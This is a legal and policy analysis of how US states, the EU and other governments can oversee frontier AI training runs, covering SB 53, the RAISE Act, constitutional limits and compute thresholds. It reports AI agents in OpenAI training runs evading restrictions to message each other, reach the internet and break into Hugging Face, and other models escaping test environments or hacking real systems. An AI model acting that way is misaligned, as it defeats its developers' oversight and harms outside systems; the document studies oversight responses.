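SB 53's most useful provision for overseeing training may be the penalty for a company that breaks its own safety framework. If a company has promised to pause when a checkpoint passes a test for dangerous capabilities, but keeps training, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That equals five hours of chip costs in the company run, though a public finding that the company broke its safety promises might hurt it more than the fine. The company also writes its own framework, and can weaken it mid-run if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

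Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in might therefore not count, unless the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

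Officials may learn more through employees. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Such an employee could report a dangerous training run that the company had no duty to disclose.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.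 The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now copies most of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and the published framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and has a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the act, and large developers will pay for it.

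New York has also added a registration duty that California lacks. Section 1428 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly has to name the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. This is weaker than a licence to train, because the law does not authorize the office to refuse a complete statement on the ground that the model is dangerous.

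The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, equal to about 18 seconds of the company run's chip costs. A developer that never filed would owe about $174,000 by the end of the run, plus its share of the office's costs. The attorney general might be able to get an injunction against a company that persistently ignored the law, but companies will probably register anyway because registering costs so little.

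### Three ways to exempt research

The laws also differ in how they treat academic research. Treatment depends on the model's purpose and the stage of the work in the EU, and on the institution in New York. California makes no exception for academic research. These differences would matter most for a university project larger than any so far, such as one using more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Project above 10^26 FLOP | EU | California | New York |
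|---|---|---|---|
| A university uses the model only for its own experiments | Exempt | Covered | Exempt if the university is in New York |
| The university publishes the weights | Probably covered | Covered | Exempt to the extent that this is academic research |
| A company trains the model with university scientists and sells it | Company covered | Company covered | Company covered |

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes models that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that publishes its model for anyone to use can hardly claim that research is the only purpose. It might still argue that it hasn't placed the model on the market, because the Act defines this as supply in the course of a commercial activity. But supply can be commercial even if it is free.

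New York's exemption is simpler to apply but less closely related to danger. It applies to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, so the same model could be exempt at Columbia but subject to the law at a private university in another state if people used it in New York. The law also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities, without requiring that it do research. The law's definition of a "person" excludes government bodies, which probably exempts public universities everywhere.

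A rich university in California could count as a large developer under SB 53, since Stanford's annual revenue is far above $500 million. A public university could argue that the word "person", which the law doesn't define, excludes state institutions. SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, if the legislature funds it. A group of experts is due to recommend terms for its use by 1 January 2027. Those terms could cover university training below the law's compute threshold, like the conditions that other public supercomputing centres could set.

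The university run is too small for most of these rules to apply. At 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it is far below the California and New York thresholds. It is well above the EU's 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model but below the one for systemic risk. If the consortium places the model on the EU market, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act exempts openly published models of this size from most of the technical documentation requirements. The Apertus team already publishes its data and code, so complying would take little extra work.

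Further training could change the legal position in Europe. The consortium would pass 10^25 FLOP if it added about 60% to the original computation. Another university that trained the published weights further would become the provider of a new model once it used more than a third of the original computation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). That threshold is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in this case. The new provider's duties would cover only its own changes.

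### The internal run under the three laws

California's and New York's laws handle the internal run much better than most older laws do. Their thresholds count both the original training and the later reinforcement learning, and the frameworks they require must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months.

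These summaries would probably give officials their first regular information about unreleased models. But a summary may arrive after training has finished, and officials can't demand the full assessment or test the model themselves. In California the developer may specify a different reasonable schedule. New York requires its office to agree to the schedule. Neither law covers models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which leaves out most of the Claude models released in 2026 if Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement about their training is right.

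The EU has a good claim to cover the internal run if the original model is already on sale there. Orrick explains that the Commission's guidelines treat all later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so the risk duties should continue through the reinforcement learning. The company could cite Recital 97 of the Act, under which the model rules should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for serving customers and don't affect people's rights. That argument would be weak if the model writes the code for the company's products, but stronger if it only helps with experiments.

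If the original model was never on the EU market, the claim is much weaker. Article 2(1) covers developers that place general-purpose models on the market, or that put AI systems into service. Pistillo points out that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. A company whose European staff use the new model might therefore be covered, but it could avoid this by using the model only in its American offices. The argument is also a stronger basis for applying the rules for AI systems than for applying the systemic-risk duties, which apply to models.

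The company might also claim the research exemption if its staff used the model only to develop better AI. Recital 25, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, discusses scientific research separately from "product-oriented" research, which suggests that work on a company's next commercial model doesn't count as purely scientific. Pistillo considers the treatment of internal use an open question, and a regulator would be unwise to rely on its being resolved in the regulator's favor.

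### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could pre-empt, or override, the two state laws by passing a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans revived the idea in November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't itself repeal a state law. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law (Pillsbury, 2026), but that law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not the training of frontier models.

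In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law.

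The Senate draft would be a reasonable exchange if the federal government gained a real power over dangerous models. But a power to block releases would not replace the states' quarterly summaries on internal use, so Congress would need to add a similar reporting duty to avoid losing information about unreleased models. The California and New York laws already allow a less drastic solution, in which the state accepts reports made under an equivalent federal system so that developers do not have to report the same incident under different rules.

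### China, South Korea and Britain

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules also require lawful training data, and under a 2024 technical standard, developers should reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful content. A developer that expects to file therefore has to make some compliance decisions before training. But the filing rules have no compute threshold and exclude companies and universities that don't serve the public, so even a large training run would fall outside them if the model were only used internally. China's separate ethics review could still apply.

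South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and meet other criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. It might be able to use such an order against a training run that had no risk assessment. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), equal to six minutes of chip costs in the company run. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

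Britain has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. When the institute lost access to Anthropic's models in June, it had no legal right to continue testing them. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A bill by Lord Holmes would create an AI regulator, but bills from individual members of the House of Lords rarely pass without the government's support.

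### Adding notice and inspection

Supporters of building on these laws can argue that the laws need only two additions, a notice before training and a power to inspect. The laws already define which developers they cover, and the companies already calculate how much computation they use and write risk assessments. California and New York have offices to receive confidential reports. An inspector could check whether a company was following its own framework, so the state would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

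New York may be able to add the notice without a new statute. Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and a developer must renew it after any material change. The office could ask for a list of planned runs above 10^26 FLOP, so that each new run would require an updated statement. Section 1429 also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements. The law lists only names, owners and contacts, so a company could object, but the broader wording would be pointless if that list were complete.

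The law's geographic scope is a bigger problem, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model still in training at a Texas data centre may not be covered yet. Inspection would also need new legislation, because a power to require reports doesn't let officials enter a data centre or test a checkpoint.

Critics of this approach can point out that legislators designed the state laws for transparency after stronger bills had failed. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut down the model in place before training began. Its final version would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold starting in 2027, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes.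 Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

This history is a good reason not to treat the state laws as incomplete licensing schemes. A licensing office needs a standard for refusing applications, a deadline for its decisions and an appeals process, and neither state law provides any of these. New York's financial regulator does have relevant experience, since it has long licensed and examined banks and has licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015. Its examiners know how to inspect a company's records and controls, but it would need to hire specialists to judge whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

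The history is a much weaker argument against requiring notice and inspection. Both would make the existing reports more reliable, which is the purpose of a transparency law. The EU already requires notice and can evaluate models, but it doesn't require permission to train. With similar powers, a state inspector could use part of the company's 174-day run to check who had access to the weights and whether the company had carried out the tests it promised. If it had not, the attorney general could sue for penalties during the run, but stopping the run would take a court order or a new law.

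## Constitutional and statutory limits on extending old laws

A developer that receives an order about a training run can challenge it on three main grounds: the order restricts free speech, no statute authorises it, or officials treated the company unfairly. Congress can supply missing authority by passing a law, and an agency can often correct unfair treatment by starting again with a better procedure. A free speech violation is harder to fix because it would also invalidate a new federal or state law.

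### Source code and weights

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish is the classic example, so an AI licensing scheme would face this objection if training or releasing a model counted as speech.

The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. The State Department refused him the export licence he needed for both his source code and the academic paper describing it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew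 the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

Two other appeals courts also treated source code as speech but gave it less protection, because code communicates ideas and also controls machines. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest and is no broader than necessary. The Second Circuit applied the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

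In February 2026 the Third Circuit reviewed these cases and rejected the slogan "code is speech". Defense Distributed, which shares files for 3D-printed guns, had argued that the First Amendment covers all code. The judges held that anyone claiming protection must show that a particular use of code communicates ideas, and that purely functional code has no protection. They compared such code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information. The company asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in August (docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

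Model weights look functional on this test. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer can't read meaning from billions of numbers whose main use is to tell a machine what to do. He allows for two exceptions. A limit on sharing weights might interfere with people's right to use a model, and someone might publish weights to protest regulation. The university run has a better claim than most because its team would publish the weights with a paper and code so that other scientists could study them. But a court could protect the paper and code without protecting the weights, and Mark and Scher also expect this result.

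### Training compared with publication

A training run communicates nothing while it is under way, so a limit on training is easier to defend than a limit on publishing. A developer could argue that a model must be trained before it can produce speech, and that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by restricting the tools of speech. In support, it could cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision striking down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use. That argument is fair against a rule that targets models because of their output, but much weaker against a rule about securing checkpoints or keeping test agents off the internet, which would apply regardless of output.

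*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects more of the development process. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as a kind of editing. Barthold says that a developer also edits when it selects training data, sets a model's goals and designs its guardrails. This argument is convincing against an order to remove socialist writers from the data or make a model praise the president. It is less convincing against a limit on the size of a training run, because size expresses no view. An order to leave out viral genomes would be a hard case. It would restrict information, but only because of what people could build with it.

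Courts have said little about whether the First Amendment protects AI models' answers. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) reports that the first court to face the question said early in the case that it was "not prepared" to call them speech. The case later settled. Lyons thinks many answers deserve protection. If higher courts agree, a regulator would face less legal risk testing whether a model can break into a computer than judging what it tells people.

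Limits on publishing research findings are the hardest to defend. A paper on a more efficient training method is ordinary scientific speech, and banning its publication would be a clear prior restraint. Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper rarely poses one, because readers still need chips, data and months of work to build a dangerous model. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The judge could rely on a statute on atomic secrets, and no such statute covers AI research.

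### Compelled reports

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, which matters for reporting duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to compelled disclosure:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial statements about a product | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
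| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled statements | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

xAI is testing these rules in a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law but applied intermediate scrutiny, and warned that xAI might still win. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

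Confidential reports to officials raise fewer problems than public ones, but courts can still block laws that require them. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring online companies to assess how their services might harm children, although the state would have kept the assessments confidential. The judges objected that companies had to give opinions about harmful content. A rule requiring an AI developer to explain whether its model is a danger to democracy would invite the same objection. The number of chips in a training run, the security around the model's weights and the results of named tests are facts, so a rule requiring developers to report them would be less open to it.

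### The tariff ruling and major questions

The major questions doctrine makes it difficult to build a large new programme on an old statute. Courts hesitate to find a power of vast economic and political significance in vague wording, and expect Congress to have granted it clearly. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency force a national shift away from coal, and in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when it stopped the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

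The latest case concerned IEEPA, the emergency powers law that might also support rules on foreign customers of cloud providers. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that a power to "regulate" importation does not normally include a power to tax it, and that Congress uses explicit terms and strict limits when it delegates tariff powers.

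Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote for them that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and that the president's role in foreign affairs did not make the tariffs lawful. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Ronald Levin, a law professor, concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may now matter less, partly because Barrett now describes it as little more than careful reading.

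A challenger to a training licence based on the Defense Production Act or export law would still have several arguments. Anthropic's spending commitments of about $895 billion are more than twice the student debt in *Nebraska*, though a licence would not cancel them. No president has used either law to decide who may do research in the United States. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls even a partial licensing system under Title I of the Defense Production Act unprecedentedly aggressive. Congress has not passed the bills on AI testing that its members have introduced, and in an earlier tobacco case the Court treated Congress's repeated refusal to give an agency a power as evidence that the agency lacked it. Mark and Scher are very probably right that a licensing regime needs a new statute.

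The government has a stronger argument for smaller measures. Asking companies for information doesn't transform an industry, and officials have used section 705 for that purpose for decades. Courts also give the government some deference on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and largely accepted the government's judgment about the danger to Americans' data. But Congress had passed that law specifically for TikTok, so the ruling is no evidence that judges will let officials act without authority from Congress.

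The tariff ruling also leaves much of IEEPA intact. The statute's powers to "investigate" and "prohibit" foreign transactions remain, and a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers fits that text much better than a tariff did. Perhaps only three justices would apply the major questions doctrine to a rule about Chinese customers, because the three dissenters wanted to exempt foreign affairs from it. But all three dissenters had joined the majorities in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, and they might well apply the doctrine to a licence for training in Texas.

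### The end of deference to agencies

Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency can no longer win just by showing that "export" or "services" might include training a model.

Judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and has kept. This weakens Commerce's position in any dispute about access to hosted models, since for years it told companies that cloud computing was a service outside the export rules. The government could answer that *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress has exempted most export decisions. That argument would help little even if it succeeded, because the Court also described interpreting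 the law as the judges' own constitutional duty.

*Loper Bright* constrains officials less where Congress has explicitly given them discretion. The Court cited words such as "appropriate" as a sign of such discretion, and section 705 contains the phrase "necessary or appropriate". A judge would still set the outer limits of that phrase but would leave officials some choice about what to ask within those limits.

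### Notice, reasons and favouritism

Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments, explain the final version and defend it in court. The Defense Production Act has its own procedure, which generally gives the public 30 days to comment on a regulation. An "is informed" letter under export law takes effect without any of these steps. The letter Anthropic received in June was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Other developers could not learn from it what to avoid.

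Even when a statute doesn't require fair procedures, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. The most useful precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he could act for national security but held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. A developer could demand the same protections before losing the use of its own chips. Its claim would be weaker if Congress required a licence that the developer had never held, which is why Mark and Scher want any new law to define when a developer becomes entitled to proceed.

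In August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, holding that the government had in effect permanently barred the company without giving it the advance notice it was owed, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In September, Anthropic lost a separate challenge in the D.C. Circuit that concerned a different statute.

An official who can act against a single firm by letter can also favour its rivals. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. In June, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Neither proves favouritism, since a customer may change suppliers and Anthropic's model may have posed a special problem. But without a published standard,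 nobody outside the government can tell whether it favoured Anthropic's rivals. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes such broad executive discretion as the administration's preferred way of regulating.

A company can sue for retaliation if officials punish it for what it said, as Anthropic did successfully in California. Such a suit works best when officials have stated their motives in public. It would do little for a company whose rival got a faster answer from officials. Rasser proposes safeguards that don't depend on proving an official's motive, including fixed terms for the reviewing agency's leaders, conflict-of-interest rules and findings that the public can read.

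### Speed in an emergency

The case for acting before taking public comments is strongest when a model is already causing harm. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a month of comments would have been too long to wait before telling OpenAI to disconnect its agents. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says his bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require frontier developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

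The June directive is the best argument for procedural safeguards. Officials acted within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak, on evidence that Anthropic disputed and outsiders could not check. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the government. If the danger was as small as Anthropic's later tests suggest, customers around the world lost service for very little gain in safety.

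Officials can act quickly and still follow a fair process if they justify an order soon after issuing it. Federal judges already do this with temporary restraining orders, which normally expire after 14 days if issued without hearing the other side. Rasser suggests a 72-hour review of a specific claim, then a temporary order that lapses unless officials produce independently checked written findings within 30 days. Congress would have to create the power to issue such orders, but Commerce can already put reasons and an expiry date in its next letter, which would make the letter easier to defend.

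### Three orders to the company run

Suppose a developer is about to start a training run in its own data centres, with no foreign staff or partners. Federal officials could send it one of three orders.

| Order | Best existing authority | Main weakness | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every month | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Questions that ask for opinions or have no link to defence | Upheld if the questions are factual and relevant |
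| Pause for inspection | Section 705 for the inspection | No clear authority for the pause | Inspection upheld with a warrant, pause probably blocked |
| Do not train | None | No statute bans domestic training | Blocked |

The monthly report has the longest legal history. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's demand for reports from salt producers. It asked only whether the agency had authority, the demand was definite enough and the information was reasonably relevant. A 174-day training run would produce five or six reports, and a court would see their cost as trivial compared with the $830 million the developer is spending on chips. Officials could lose on individual questions, but a court would probably uphold the rest of the order.

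The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, including government inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting a violation if they are following a neutral inspection plan. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as selling guns, but AI training has too short a history of regulation to qualify. A developer that refused entry could therefore delay inspectors by a few days but probably couldn't keep them out.

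The pause is harder to justify because Section 705 lets officials inspect premises and records but has no provision for stopping work. The developer saves checkpoints, so officials could test a copy while the run continued, which weakens any argument that they can't inspect a model that changes every second. Without a need to stop the chips, the order would look like a temporary ban, and a two-week pause would cost about $67 million if the chips stood idle. The government would do better to ask a judge for an injunction, which requires evidence that the developer has broken some law or is about to.

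An order not to train fails on almost every legal ground. The Defense Production Act has no general power to forbid production, and export law and IEEPA require a foreign element that this run lacks. The order would clearly raise a major question. It would also raise a serious free speech issue, since a complete ban goes further than is needed to secure or test the model. The president could claim an inherent power to protect the country, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

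An unlawful order can still delay a run until a judge blocks it. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's first designation of Anthropic within the month, which is quick for a court. The steel case took eight weeks from seizure to final decision, long enough for a developer with a site as large as Colossus 2 to complete the company run four times.

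## Practical gaps when the run is very large

Even if Congress gave an agency clear legal authority to inspect, set terms for or stop any training run in the United States, the agency would still have to find the runs that matter, reach them in time and understand what it saw. The companies it oversaw would have far more money and chips than it does. Even with those resources, one of them took weeks in the summer of 2026 to understand what its own models were doing.

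### Harm before release

Most existing laws and review systems take effect when a developer exports, sells or releases something. OpenAI had done none of these with the model that did most of the damage in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) describes as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the break-in. US officials had examined GPT-5.6 before its launch on 9 July, but they had no procedure that would have brought the internal model to their attention.

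OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to reinforcement learning runs in May and June, when agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet despite the company's restrictions. An internal team saw some of this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July and told the public of its involvement two days later, about eight weeks after the internal team first saw the behavior. An agency that could order a halt but had no right to be told about such observations would have had no information to act on.

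Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was treating such accidents as the first real test of the EU's rules.

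The best remedy is a reporting duty triggered by an event that staff can observe inside the company, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. If the duty covered only "serious" incidents, the people who dismissed the June alert would probably not have reported it. The evaluation group METR wants independent investigators to go further and trace misbehaviour back to the training runs that reinforced it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Both measures could stop a company from repeating an accident in the next run, though neither would prevent the first one.

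### Why total FLOP is a weakening measure

An agency can't examine every training run, so it needs a way to choose which ones to review. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, because developers can calculate total FLOP in advance and auditors can check it afterwards. But the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of this trend. One has the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halving every eight months, and the other two have it falling by a factor of about three or four a year. On the fastest estimate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take this much in two years:

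10^26 ÷ 4² ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

This is the size of the university run. Even the slowest estimate gives 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the original threshold.

Size is also a poor guide to which current model is strongest. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer notes that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Both estimates are below the threshold in California and New York.

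Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that post-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute and that observers put it at 10 to 20% by mid-2025. They ask whether the total should include the compute that generates artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that engineers repeat from an earlier checkpoint. A legislature can answer these questions, but two states may answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to arrange its work so that less of its compute counts.

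Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A small model trained on a larger one's answers gains much of the larger model's ability, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains, so the compute used to train the small model is a poor guide to what it can do. An official would have to know which model produced the answers it was trained on.

A developer can also use more compute after release, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that works this way. None of the threshold laws it surveys counts this later compute. Adding it to the total would not work well, because nobody knows during training how long future users will let the model reason. It makes more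 sense to test the model with ample time to reason.

The number of models above each threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 24 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 (90% range 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Its central forecast for 2028 is 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that about 10 to 80 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time.

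No compute threshold can both keep a regulator's caseload manageable and keep covering the same abilities, because the first requires raising the threshold and the second requires lowering it by a factor of three or four every year. Letting an agency update the number is better than fixing it in a statute, but the agency would still have to accept either a larger caseload or reduced coverage. Compute remains useful as a first filter because very large runs are worth asking about, but falling below the threshold is a bad reason to ignore a run.

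### Testing abilities or regulating the company

An alternative is to regulate models according to what they can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 that took a version of this approach. The draft would have covered any model trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This wording accounts for better algorithms, but it requires someone to predict the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

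Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious objection to rules that apply only after a model proves dangerous. A developer that would face new duties after finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. They also point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training. The first objection is a strong argument against using test results to decide which developers the law covers. It is much weaker for developers the law already covers, because the law can require them to run the tests.

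Their own proposal is to regulate the company. For example, the rules could cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company would have duties such as guarding its algorithms, screening staff and monitoring internal use. These would apply across all its work, so nobody would need to decide whether another round of reinforcement learning had produced a "new" model. The company might also have to report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found in any model it was training or storing.

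This suits the internal run particularly well. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that privately uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other systems and people involved. They also describe two models that are tolerable separately but dangerous together, because one is skilled at acting autonomously and the other knows about biological weapons. Regulators could miss both cases if the rules had them examine one model at a time.

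| Test case | Covered by a 10^26 threshold? | Covered by an abilities test? | Covered by a $1 billion spending test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company run | Yes | Only once someone tests the model | Almost certainly |
| University run | No | Only if tests find a danger | No |
| Internal run | Depends on how the law counts later training | Only if the company tests and reports | Yes, if the company is a large developer |
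| Overseas run | Depends on its size | Only with the developer's cooperation | Depends on its spending and the law's reach abroad |

The claim about the company run needs the qualifier "almost certainly" because the run's chips cost about $830 million, slightly below the limit. But developers spend heavily on experiments as well as final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if half of that goes to research, OpenAI's research compute spending would be 25 times the proposed limit.

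A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier companies, this would be easy to spot. That seems right for the best-known developers.

They admit they have less of an answer to the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. Compute thresholds weaken as the compute needed for a given ability falls, and spending limits weaken even faster because chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls to a third each year, its cost falls by a factor of about 4.5. An ability that cost $830 million would then cost about $9 million three years later, roughly what the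 university run costs now.

Regulating the largest companies is a good way to learn about new dangers early, with perhaps a few years to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce them. Once they can, regulating only the largest companies isn't enough. A sensible law could cover any developer that passes either a spending limit or a compute threshold, so that it applies to both a small company with one huge run and a rich company with many small ones.

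### What an outsider can see

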